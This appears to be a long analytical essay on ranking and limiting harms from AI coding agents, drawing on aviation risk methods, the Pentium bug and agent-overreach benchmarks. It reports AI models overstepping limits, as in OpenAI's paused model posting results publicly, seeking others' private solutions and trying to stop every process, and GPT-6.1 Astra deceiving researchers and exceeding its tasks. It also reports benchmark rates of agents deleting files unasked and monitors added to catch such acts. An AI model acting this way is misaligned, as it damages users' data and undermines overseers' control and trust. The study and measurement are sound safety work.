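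His argument seems right for an agent with millions of users. If the developer knows that a flaw will ruin about 36 people a year, it shouldn't treat the harm as trivial just because it can't name them. At 10,000 sessions a day, the same flaw would ruin one person about every 27 years, so the moral case for fixing it early grows stronger as use grows.

People who don't use the agent have a complaint even *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel and is killed by debris falling from a plane. A person whose computing job is deleted by someone else's agent is in a similar position, because he bore the risk without getting the benefit.

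### A law and a developer that start from severity

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in that incident; carried out a cyberattack, or acts equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

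A million small losses therefore fall outside the definition. If each of the invented agent's overreaches cost $200, users would lose about $1.1 billion a year, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A faulty update that deleted a million people's files on the same day is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define "incident". The deletion would also have to fit one of the three kinds of conduct, most plausibly evading the user's control.

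The Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and lets them set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't address minor overreaches or tell developers to fix catastrophic risks before everything else.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the Act, uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from a single incident as examples of severe harm. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI selects risks for this scrutiny by their severity, but it considers both the scale of the harm and its probability when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

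In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described a decision that comes closer to putting the worst outcome first. It had paused access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one incident, the model published its results in a public code repository, although it had been told to post them only to Slack, an internal messaging tool. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI doesn't give the number of incidents.

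The known damage was small and the model had few users, so these incidents would probably have been a low priority if ranked by expected harm at that volume. OpenAI paused the model because its existing tests had missed the behaviour, and because a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions. The company was also concerned that a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would approve.

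OpenAI then built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July, and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

The episode shows that a developer will sometimes act on a few serious incidents before measuring how often they happen. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a public product, since withdrawing an agent from 35 million weekly users would cost far more. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but argued that the new safeguards mostly catch bad actions without reducing the model's tendency to attempt them. If he is right, a serious incident deserves priority even if it did little damage, partly because it reveals what the model tends to attempt.

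### Deciding which outcomes are credible

The strongest practical objection to ranking issues by their worst outcome is that they may all tie. An agent with access to a command line can usually delete or send anything its user can, so almost any flaw that makes it act on the wrong target could, with enough bad luck, destroy a business. Issue A began as a stray deletion in a tidying task, but the deleted file could be the only copy of a company's accounts. If A, B and C can all end in bankruptcy, the obvious way to break the tie is to ask how likely each bankruptcy is, which means ranking by expected harm again.

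Another objection is that the team may never get round to frequent small harms. Suppose it finds a new severe flaw every two weeks, and each takes two weeks to fix. It would never start on A, which would keep costing users about $27 million a year. Even a single severe flaw can delay the fix for A too long. If C took 100 days to fix, users would lose $7.5 million to A in that time, while C's expected harm over the same period is $500,000.

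Defenders of the rule can reply that only credible outcomes count. A team could require a written account of how the flaw would lead to the disaster, with evidence that each step happens. For A, testers have seen the agent delete files outside the named folder, and some businesses surely keep important records without a backup, so the loss of a company's accounts is credible. A claim that the same deletion could shut down a power station would depend on several steps that nobody has seen.

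But whether an outcome is credible also depends on its probability and the size of the deployment. At 10,000 sessions a day, a disaster that occurs in one session in a billion would happen about once every 270 years, and most people would ignore it. At 10 million sessions a day, it would happen about every 100 days. A team that judges credibility by imagining a single session will dismiss outcomes that some of its users are almost certain to suffer.

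Who makes the judgment also matters. Under California's law, a risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and in practice the developer makes the first assessment. OpenAI describes its decisions about thresholds as holistic judgments, made with advice from an internal safety group and, where appropriate, outside experts. The developer knows the most about its agent, but it saves money whenever it decides an outcome is too far-fetched to count.

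Even a careful grader can find it hard to judge a failure by its worst credible outcome. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with its new safeguards in place, the safeguards missed one case in which the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI judged the incident low-severity. That rating fairly describes what happened, but someone grading by worst credible outcome would ask what the command could have interrupted on a customer's machine.

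Taleb and colleagues would require anyone proposing an action that risks true ruin to prove that it is safe. Applying that standard to every overreach would stop almost any release, since nobody can prove that a command-line agent will never destroy something important. It would be more workable for the developer to publish a numerical cutoff for each level of severity, such as one closed business per year across all users, and let outsiders check its estimates against those cutoffs. The team could then rank whatever falls within the cutoffs by expected harm.

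## The case for setting limits first and ranking what remains

A team can also combine the two rankings. It first decides how many events it will tolerate at each level of severity, across all users. If a flaw exceeds its limit, the team holds the release until it has brought the flaw under that limit. The team then ranks the remaining flaws by expected harm divided by repair time, which is Smith's rule.

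The table shows limits that the invented agent's developer might choose, converted into rates at 10 million sessions a day.

| Severity of one event | Most events tolerated per year | Same limit as a rate per session | Events the team expects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business closes | 1 | 2.7 in 10 billion | Issue C: 0.04 |
| Loss of $100,000 or more | 100 | 2.7 in 100 million | Issue A's rare large losses, if they exist: about 550 |
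| Loss of $1,000 to $100,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 in 1 million | Issue B: 7,300 |
| Loss under $1,000 | 10 million | 2.7 in 1,000 | Issue A: 5.5 million |

Issue C came first when the team ranked by worst outcome, but here it is well within its limit. The result for issue A depends on what the deleted files were worth. If every overreach costs $5, all three issues pass and the queue is B, A, C. If one overreach in 10,000 costs $500,000, A exceeds the second limit and blocks the release.

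The team could lift the block without finishing A's ten-day fix if it prevented about 82% of the large losses. The two-day check from the earlier example stops 60% of A's harm, which would leave about 220 large losses a year, so the team would need another safeguard, such as the bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### Why a limit gets stricter as use grows

To turn a limit into a rate, the team divides the number of events it will tolerate by the number of sessions. The invented agent runs 3.65 billion sessions a year, so one business closure a year means a rate of 1 / 3,650,000,000, or about 2.7 in 10 billion. At 10,000 sessions a day, the same limit would allow 2.7 in 10 million, which is a thousand times more lenient. (A set of 2,000 trials can't confirm either rate.)

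Growth in use therefore matters more than it did under expected harm alone, because it can push a flaw over its limit without changing the flaws' order. If use grew by 1.8% a day, the earlier figure for OpenAI's agents, issue B would exceed its limit in under three weeks and issue A in about five. The team should check each flaw against the volume it expects before the next release, since launch-day volume may soon be out of date.

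A limit of one closure a year is also only an average. If closures happen independently at exactly that rate, 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. A developer that wants a 95% chance of a year without closures needs a rate of about 1.4 in 100 billion. Because the number of closures varies by chance, a single one doesn't prove that the agent is over its limit, though it is a good reason to investigate.

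### One limit for each user and one for all users

A limit on the total number of events doesn't protect users of a small product. If the agent had only 1,000 users, a limit of 100 large losses a year would allow one user in ten to lose $100,000.

The developer could instead limit each user's risk, for instance to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large loss per year. This works well for 1,000 users, but 35 million users at that level of risk would suffer 350 large losses a year. With these numbers, the individual limit is stricter below 10 million users and the total limit is stricter above that. A product that might grow past 10 million users needs both limits.

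The individual limit also matters in a large product when the risk is uneven. Suppose the agent causes 100 large losses a year, and all of them fall on the 1% of users with an unusual file layout. The total is within its limit, but each of those 350,000 users has a 1 in 3,500 chance of a large loss, about 29 times the individual limit. The team would miss this if it checked only the average user.

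The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for RAPEX, its alert system for dangerous consumer products, are an example of an individual limit used alone. Authorities grade a hazard by the severity of the injury and its probability over the lifetime of one product. The grade doesn't depend on how many products were sold, though an authority can still consider that number when deciding what to do. A hazard that could kill counts as low risk if the probability is under one in a million. A product with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing somebody would therefore get the same grade whether the maker sold a thousand or 100 million, although selling 100 million would lead to about 50 deaths. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's policy, by contrast, counts the units consumers own.

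### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known numerical safety limit comes from aircraft certification. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

European certification guidance explains the figure. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number the guidance calls arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

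This limit doesn't get stricter as the fleet grows. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly 14.4 million hours a year in total. One type of failure at its limit would destroy an aircraft about once every 70 years. If all 100 types were at their limits, the fleet would lose about 1.4 aircraft a year.

### How the FAA forecasts accidents from a known defect

Once aircraft are in service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a different method, which takes the size of the fleet into account. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out how engineers should estimate the deaths a defect will cause if nobody fixes it. The current text is a draft revision of a 2011 edition. The FAA released the draft for public comment in 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

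For a defect that strikes at a constant rate, the two main formulas are:

fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

individual risk = F × CP × FIR

F is how often the defect shows up per flight hour. U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft, and T is the number of days, so U × Σ × T is the fleet's total flying time. CP is the chance that the defect leads to an accident once it shows up. EO is the number of people on board, and FIR is the share of them who would die in such an accident.

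Fleet risk is the expected number of deaths, much like the expected harm from a flaw in an agent. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying per flight hour, regardless of the size of the fleet. The draft has a guideline for each, shown here for aircraft that carry at least 150 people.

| Decision | Guideline for the whole fleet | Guideline for one person, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the defect is a safety issue | 3 expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life | 1 in 10 million |
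| Whether the risk is acceptable while a fix is on its way | 3 expected deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident | Above 1 in 1 million, consider urgent action |
| Whether to stop carrying passengers | None | 1 in 100,000 |

FAA staff rank by the expected harm over the next 90 days. The overall approach is close to the combined view, though the FAA calls these figures guidelines and says they don't compel anyone to act.

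The second row also gives the team a deadline. Dividing the allowed deaths by the expected deaths per day gives the number of days before the defect uses up the allowance. A developer could do the same with an agent already in use. If the developer will tolerate 20 more large losses while it works on a fix, and expects 1.5 a day, it has about 13 days.

The draft also has a rule that would help decide which outcomes are credible. An engineer may calculate individual risk for an unusually dangerous combination of conditions only if the combination is likely to occur on at least ten future flights. A developer could similarly count an unlucky combination of conditions as credible if it expects the combination to occur in at least ten sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, the agent would meet a one-in-a-million combination about ten times on its first day.

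### The forecast between the two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond. It had also decided that the permanent fix was to change the design.

On 3 December, FAA staff used TARAM to estimate the risk of leaving MCAS uncorrected. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force. It put the fleet at 4,800 aircraft and its life at 30 years. An FAA review board in Seattle saw the analysis on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the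 meantime.

Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, adding nearly 150 in the five months after the first crash, for a total of 387. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing everyone on board. At the time, Boeing's target date for the new software was 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

The FAA's most important assumption was that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken about 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

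AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the FAA's analysis "correct" at a hearing in December 2019. The FAA did forecast more crashes, but its rate was probably far too low. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With at most 387 aircraft flying, that rate implies about a 1% chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March. If half of pilots would have failed to respond, instead of 1 in 100, the chance would have been about 40%.

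The first crash already suggested that the rate was too low. Under the draft handbook, engineers are supposed to apply their estimated rate to past flights and compare the result with what happened. About 240 aircraft were in service by the time of the Lion Air crash. Even if all of them had flown since the model's certification in March 2017, the FAA's rate would imply only 0.04 crashes by then, and there had been one. This comparison is a little unfair, because the FAA assumed that the emergency directive was in force when it estimated the rate. Still, a gap that large should have made the reviewers doubt the figure for pilots.

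The FAA also allowed too much time for the fix. Its forecast works out at about 7.8 deaths a year for a fleet of 387. At that rate, counting from the review board's meeting, the fleet would reach the draft's stricter guideline of 1 expected death in about 47 days, around 27 January, and its guideline of 3 in about 141 days, around 1 May. The FAA didn't expect a fix until July. Even with its optimistic assumption about pilots, the forecast was bad enough to justify a faster response. This doesn't show that the FAA broke its own rules, because the draft came in 2025, long after the crashes.

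The method did identify MCAS as a serious problem. The forecast of 2,900 deaths was nearly a thousand times the draft's guideline for a safety issue. The FAA also found that the risk per flight hour was above its guideline, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. But no rule tied these results to a decision to stop flying. The Transportation Department's inspector general later asked the FAA to document how it makes such decisions, including when to ground a fleet, HSToday reported.

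The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) also found that the FAA had no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. By then, the FAA had only one recognized expert on the method. The new draft recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, such as human reliability.

A team that relies on users to catch an agent's mistakes could easily make the same error about people. Suppose the team assumes users will refuse 99% of dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6%. If the agent's users behave like those testers, 86 times as many dangerous commands will get through as the team expected.

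### A safety bar without a published number

AI developers also say their models have to meet a safety bar. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% with the new model. In a product that handles 50 million turns a day, that increase would mean 10,000 more violations a day. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar in this area, but it didn't say alongside that judgment what rate would have failed. An outsider can't tell whether 0.07% was well below the limit or close to it, or whether the limit would be lower for a product with ten times as many users.

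A safety standard can stop a release even if the company hasn't published it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

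*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model didn't always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This is good evidence that a developer will hold back a release over a breach even when it has a strong commercial reason not to. But "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify how often the model overreached or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. If the company changed the bar before its next release, its customers would have no way of knowing.

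### Whether the limits are too arbitrary or too costly

One objection to setting limits first is that the numbers are arbitrary. Nothing in the invented agent's data shows that 100 large losses a year are tolerable and 101 are not. Aviation's limit has the same weakness, because assuming 50 possible catastrophic failures instead of 100 would have doubled the allowance for each.

Defenders can reply that the team has to draw a line somewhere to release anything, and that a number chosen in advance is harder to adjust when a deadline is close. Outsiders can also check it. These are good reasons to publish the limits, but they don't show that any particular limit is right. A team can partly address this by testing whether its decision would change if the limit were halved or doubled. A's 550 large losses would exceed a limit of 50, 100 or 200, so choosing among those limits wouldn't change the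 decision about A.

A more serious objection is that blocking a release can cost more than it saves. Suppose the new version saves users a minute per session, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour. Holding it back then costs users $5 million a day. Even with the rare $500,000 losses, A does only $825,000 of harm a day, so a team that trusted its estimates and cared only about the total would release the new version.

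The case for the block therefore depends on the arguments in the previous section. The team may suspect that its estimate of the harm is far too low, or it may think that saving a minute for each of millions of people can't justify ruining a few. Neither argument applies to small losses that the developer can repay, so the table's limit of 10 million minor losses is hard to defend as a release blocker. The team would probably do better to leave those losses to the ranking. Limits make the most sense for harm that is permanent or too large for the developer to compensate.

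Flaws can also accumulate just below a limit. If the limit applies to each flaw separately, 40 flaws like B would all pass and together cause 292,000 losses a year, 29 times the number the developer said it would tolerate. TARAM has this weakness too, since engineers normally compare one defect at a time with the guidelines. A developer might also split one flaw into several to keep each part under the limit.

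The remedy is to apply one limit to all flaws at the same level combined, as aviation does when it divides one allowance among 100 failures. B would then use 73% of its level's allowance, leaving 2,700 events a year for all the other flaws at that level. The drawback is that a tiny new flaw could block a release because older flaws had used up the allowance. The team wouldn't have to fix the new flaw, though. It could make whichever fix at that level removes enough events in the least time.

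A developer could still keep a loss below a limit by undervaluing it, for example by putting a lost customer list at $99,000 instead of $100,000. But a flaw that stays within its limit still goes into the ranking. If it caused 9,000 losses of $99,000 a year, its expected harm would be about $2.4 million a day, and it would rank ahead of A and B unless the fix took months.

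## What a few failures in testing say about the rate in use

The 0.15% rate for issue A, the invented agent's stray deletions, comes from 3 failures in 2,000 trials. The forecast of 15,000 a day is right only if 3 is close to the average number of failures in 2,000 such trials, the trials were independent, the scenarios resembled real sessions, and real sessions give the flaw about as many chances to occur as the trials did. An error in either of the last two assumptions can change the forecast by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

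### How much chance alone can change the count

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. For 3 failures in 2,000 trials, the exact interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.44%, or from 3,100 to 43,800 overreaches a day. If the true rate were at the upper end, a team would see 3 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, the team would see 3 or more only 2.5% of the time.

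The top of this range is just above 40,000 a day, the rate at which A overtakes issue B (the damaged databases) in the queue, so their ranking is uncertain. The developer's limit of 10 million small losses a year is about 27,400 a day. An agent failing at exactly that rate would show 3 or fewer failures in 2,000 trials about 20% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that A is within its limit.

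More trials narrow the range, but slowly. If the team ran 20,000 trials and saw 30 overreaches, the range would be 10,100 to 21,400 a day. With 300 overreaches in 200,000 trials, it would be 13,400 to 16,800.

A test with no failures also leaves the true rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of 2,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^2000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. More generally, a team that sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The invented agent could therefore pass all 2,000 trials and still overreach 15,000 times a day.

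Chance also misleads a team that looks for many flaws at once. Suppose the team tests for 40 kinds of overreach, each with a true rate of 0.05%. It should see about one failure of each kind in 2,000 trials, but around three kinds will show three or more failures by chance. Those kinds will look the most urgent, and their estimated rates will be at least three times too high. The team can correct this by running fresh trials of the top-ranked kinds and estimating their rates from the new results alone.

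### Running the same scenario many times

Language models don't always respond the same way, so testers often run each scenario repeatedly. Suppose the 2,000 trials were 100 scenarios with 20 runs each. If the agent deletes the wrong file because of how one scenario's folders look, it will probably do so again in some other runs of that scenario. The team therefore learns less from those 20 runs than it would from 20 new scenarios.

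Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For a rare failure, r is roughly the chance that another run of a scenario fails if one run has failed. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. With 20 runs per scenario and r = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 2,000 trials provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

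The table shows approximately what a clean test would rule out for different values of r.

| r | Independent trials that 2,000 are worth | Highest rate still plausible after no failures | Overreaches per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 0.43% | 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 1.6% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |

After a clean test, the team has to assume a value for r because it has no failures to estimate it from. If there are failures, the team can make a rough estimate. Suppose all 3 overreaches happened in the same scenario. For each failed run, 2 of the other 19 also failed, so r is about 0.1.

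In that case, the team has learned that 1 scenario in 100 leads to overreaching, and that the agent overreaches in 15% of that scenario's runs. The exact interval for 1 in 100 is 0.03% to 5.4%. At a 15% failure rate, that works out to roughly 400 to 82,000 overreaches a day, and allowing for error in the 15% would widen the range. If the 3 overreaches came from three different scenarios, the original range of 3,100 to 43,800 is about right. A reader who knows only that there were 3 overreaches in 2,000 runs can't tell which range to use.

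### Correcting for the choice of situations

Testers usually choose situations where they expect trouble. Suppose all 2,000 trials asked the agent to clean up files, but only 1 real session in 500 involves such a request. The agent would then handle 20,000 of these sessions a day and overreach in 0.15% of them, or 30, compared with 15,000 in the original forecast. At $5 each, A would cost users $150 a day. The $100,000 fix would take nearly two years to pay for itself, instead of the original estimate of under two days.

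The general method is to estimate a rate for each type of situation and weight it by how common that type is in real use:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + ...

Each w is the share of real sessions of one type, and each p is the failure rate in that type. The shares have to add up to 1, so a forecast has to cover every type of session. The forecast of 30 overreaches a day is weakest here, because it assumes that the agent never overreaches in the 499 of every 500 sessions that aren't clean-up sessions, which nobody tested. If the agent overreaches in 1 in 100,000 of those, that adds about 100 overreaches a day, more than three times the number from clean-up sessions.

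Now suppose the team had divided its 2,000 trials among three types of session, and all 3 overreaches occurred in clean-ups.

| Type of session | Real sessions per day | Trials | Overreaches in trials | Forecast per day | Highest plausible number per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up files | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 60 | 175 |
| Changing a live system | 100,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Everything else | 9,880,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 74,000 |

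Almost all the uncertainty comes from everyday sessions, which received only a fifth of the trials. Concentrating on risky situations is a good way to find flaws, but a team that also wants to forecast totals needs many more trials of everyday sessions.

Selected tests can also underestimate the failure rate in use. Testers may write clear requests and build tidy folders, while real users write "delete the old one" in a folder with four old files. In that case, adjusting the mix of test cases to match real use would raise the forecast.

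### How often users give the flaw a chance

In 1994, Intel and IBM argued publicly about a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which sometimes gave slightly wrong answers to divisions because five entries were missing from a table on the chip. The cause was not in dispute, and mathematicians could describe the defect very precisely. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gave a new proof of a pattern that every at-risk divisor shares, and showed that the worst error is around 0.00001 for numbers between 1 and 2. But the companies' estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer were very far apart. The figures below come from IBM Research (1994), which set out both sides' assumptions.

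| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time until one error | 9 million days | 24 days |

Intel gave its result as once in 27,000 years, although 9 million days is closer to 24,600 years. The estimates differ by a factor of about 380,000. The error rate accounts for a factor of 90, and the number of divisions for a factor of 4,200.

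Intel's error rate had hardly any sampling error. The company ran more than a trillion test cases, according to Gwennap's December 1994 trade-journal analysis, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* At Intel's rate, that many cases would produce over 100 errors. But Intel wrongly assumed that users divide random numbers. When the chip subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it stores a number slightly different from 3, and such near-integers are much more likely to trigger the flaw. IBM estimated that 1 in 1,000 divisors from simple decimal sums was at risk, and that 1 in 100,000 numerators would cause an error with such a divisor.

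The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found that the Pentium bug's error rate could range from 1 in 40 billion to 1 in a few thousand, depending on the application, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. No amount of testing on random numbers would have revealed this variation.

IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet performs nearly 4,700 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. Gwennap pointed out that most of these repeat earlier divisions with the same numbers, and a division that came out right the first time will come out right again. IBM had in effect counted reruns of one scenario, for which r equals 1, as independent trials. Gwennap also thought IBM's error rate was probably an extreme upper bound, because it ignored how often people divide whole numbers.

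Gwennap added that many more users would have noticed errors if IBM were right. This argument is weaker, since he also said that over 80% of the errors appear beyond the sixth digit, where a typical spreadsheet user wouldn't see them. But his case against the number of divisions IBM assumed is convincing, and Intel was probably much closer to the truth for ordinary users. Some engineers' programs, however, performed up to 100 million divisions a day by Gwennap's estimate, enough for an error about every three months.

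Even Intel's estimate implied some errors across all users. According to an editorial in the same issue, *Intel’s Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, 270,000 heavy spreadsheet users would encounter a total of 10 errors a year. Gwennap estimated that there were 4 to 5 million flawed chips. If each were used by a heavy spreadsheet user, Intel's figure would mean about 170 errors a year, and IBM's would mean about 190,000 a day.

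An agent's developer is better placed than Intel was, because it can count sessions on its own servers. But the flaw may have more chances to appear in a session than in a trial. If each trial involved one deletion and a real clean-up involves ten different ones, the chance of an overreach per session could be nearly ten times the test rate. If the session instead involves ten attempts at the same command, the chance may hardly rise.

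### How the wording of a request changes the rate

Everyone in the Pentium dispute could agree on what the chip would do with two particular numbers. An agent's behaviour on a task is harder to establish, because small changes to the test can greatly alter the failure rate.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that measures overreach on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent fails if it takes any action that the researchers defined in advance as a trap, such as deleting the password file. They kept a scenario only if a scripted careless agent fell into traps that a scripted careful one avoided.

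The researchers wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overreached in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it.

A developer that always spells out the permissions in its tests could therefore see a clean result and release an agent that often overreaches when users don't spell them out. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request, removing the statement raised the GLM-4.6 rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Results on the 76 scenarios also varied between runs. With no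 statement of permissions, the rate for a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues varied the wording more systematically in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 tasks involved in operating software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions, which makes 2,208 requests. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The files and tools stay the same throughout.

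How precisely the user identified the target had the largest effect. Agents that acted hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the request named the target exactly, and 75.1% of the time when the request was vaguest. The potential damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of low-damage runs and 64.0% of high-damage runs. So a team can't assume that its agent fails less often when the stakes are high.

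Each task appears 32 times, so the 2,208 requests also provide much less information than 2,208 independent tests would. If r were 0.5, they would provide about as much as 130 independent tests.

### How the product and the scoring change the rate

A model's overreach rate also depends on the product it runs in, which is the software that gives the model its tools and determines when it should stop and ask. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four products in the main OverEager-Gen benchmark.

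| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, a product that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its low rates didn't come from doing less work.

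Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the earlier one, got almost the opposite ranking in *SNARE*. They tested the same four products with five models, running each of the 20 pairs 500 times, and found overreach in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands with Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in the earlier benchmark and 42.8% in this one.

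SNARE is designed to provoke overreach. It covers 24 kinds, and each pair faced every kind at least 15 times, which used 360 of its 500 runs. An algorithm steered the other 140 towards the kinds of scenario that had most often made that pair overreach. Each scenario also included one or two small changes meant to put pressure on the agent.

The steering may not explain much of the gap, since the overreach rate stayed roughly flat while the algorithm was learning. The scoring probably explains more. In OverEager-Gen, a run counts as an overreach only if it triggers a trap that the researchers defined beforehand. SNARE also counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, even if the user would have been happy with it. The broader rule catches damage the researchers didn't anticipate, but also produces more false alarms.

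False alarms affected the narrower rule too. Two people reviewed 50 of the OverEager-Gen runs, including 25 that the automatic rules had flagged. Their combined verdict upheld 19 of the 25 flags, so roughly a quarter of the flagged runs were probably fine. They found no overreach in the other 25 runs, but they could see the automatic verdicts, which may have influenced them. By the rule of three, finding no missed overreach in 25 runs is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%. If the scoring rule missed 3 overreaches among the invented agent's 1,997 apparently clean trials, the estimate would be half what it should be.

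The choice of denominator can hide a difference between agents. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the UnderSpecBench runs in which it acted. Their abstract gives the same percentages for "runs", without mentioning that they cover only runs in which the agent acted. The figure to multiply by the volume of use is the share of all runs, including those where the agent asked a question or stopped, and it ranges from 27.0% to 46.3%. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in only 48%, so DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all runs and Haiku in 27.0%.

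### Why none of these percentages is a deployment rate

The table shows what would happen if a team applied each benchmark's rates directly to the invented agent's 10 million daily sessions.

| Benchmark | How the researchers chose scenarios | Lowest and highest rate | Overreaches per day at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverEager-Gen | Every scenario contains a trap | 0.2% to 27.7% | 20,000 to 2.8 million |
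| SNARE | Some runs steered towards past failures, all with added pressure | 4.8% to 57.2% | 480,000 to 5.7 million |
| UnderSpecBench | Most requests leave something unclear | 27.0% to 46.3% | 2.7 million to 4.6 million |

At SNARE's average rate, someone with 500 sessions a year would experience about 98 overreaches. Some would be hard to spot, but people would probably stop using such an agent.

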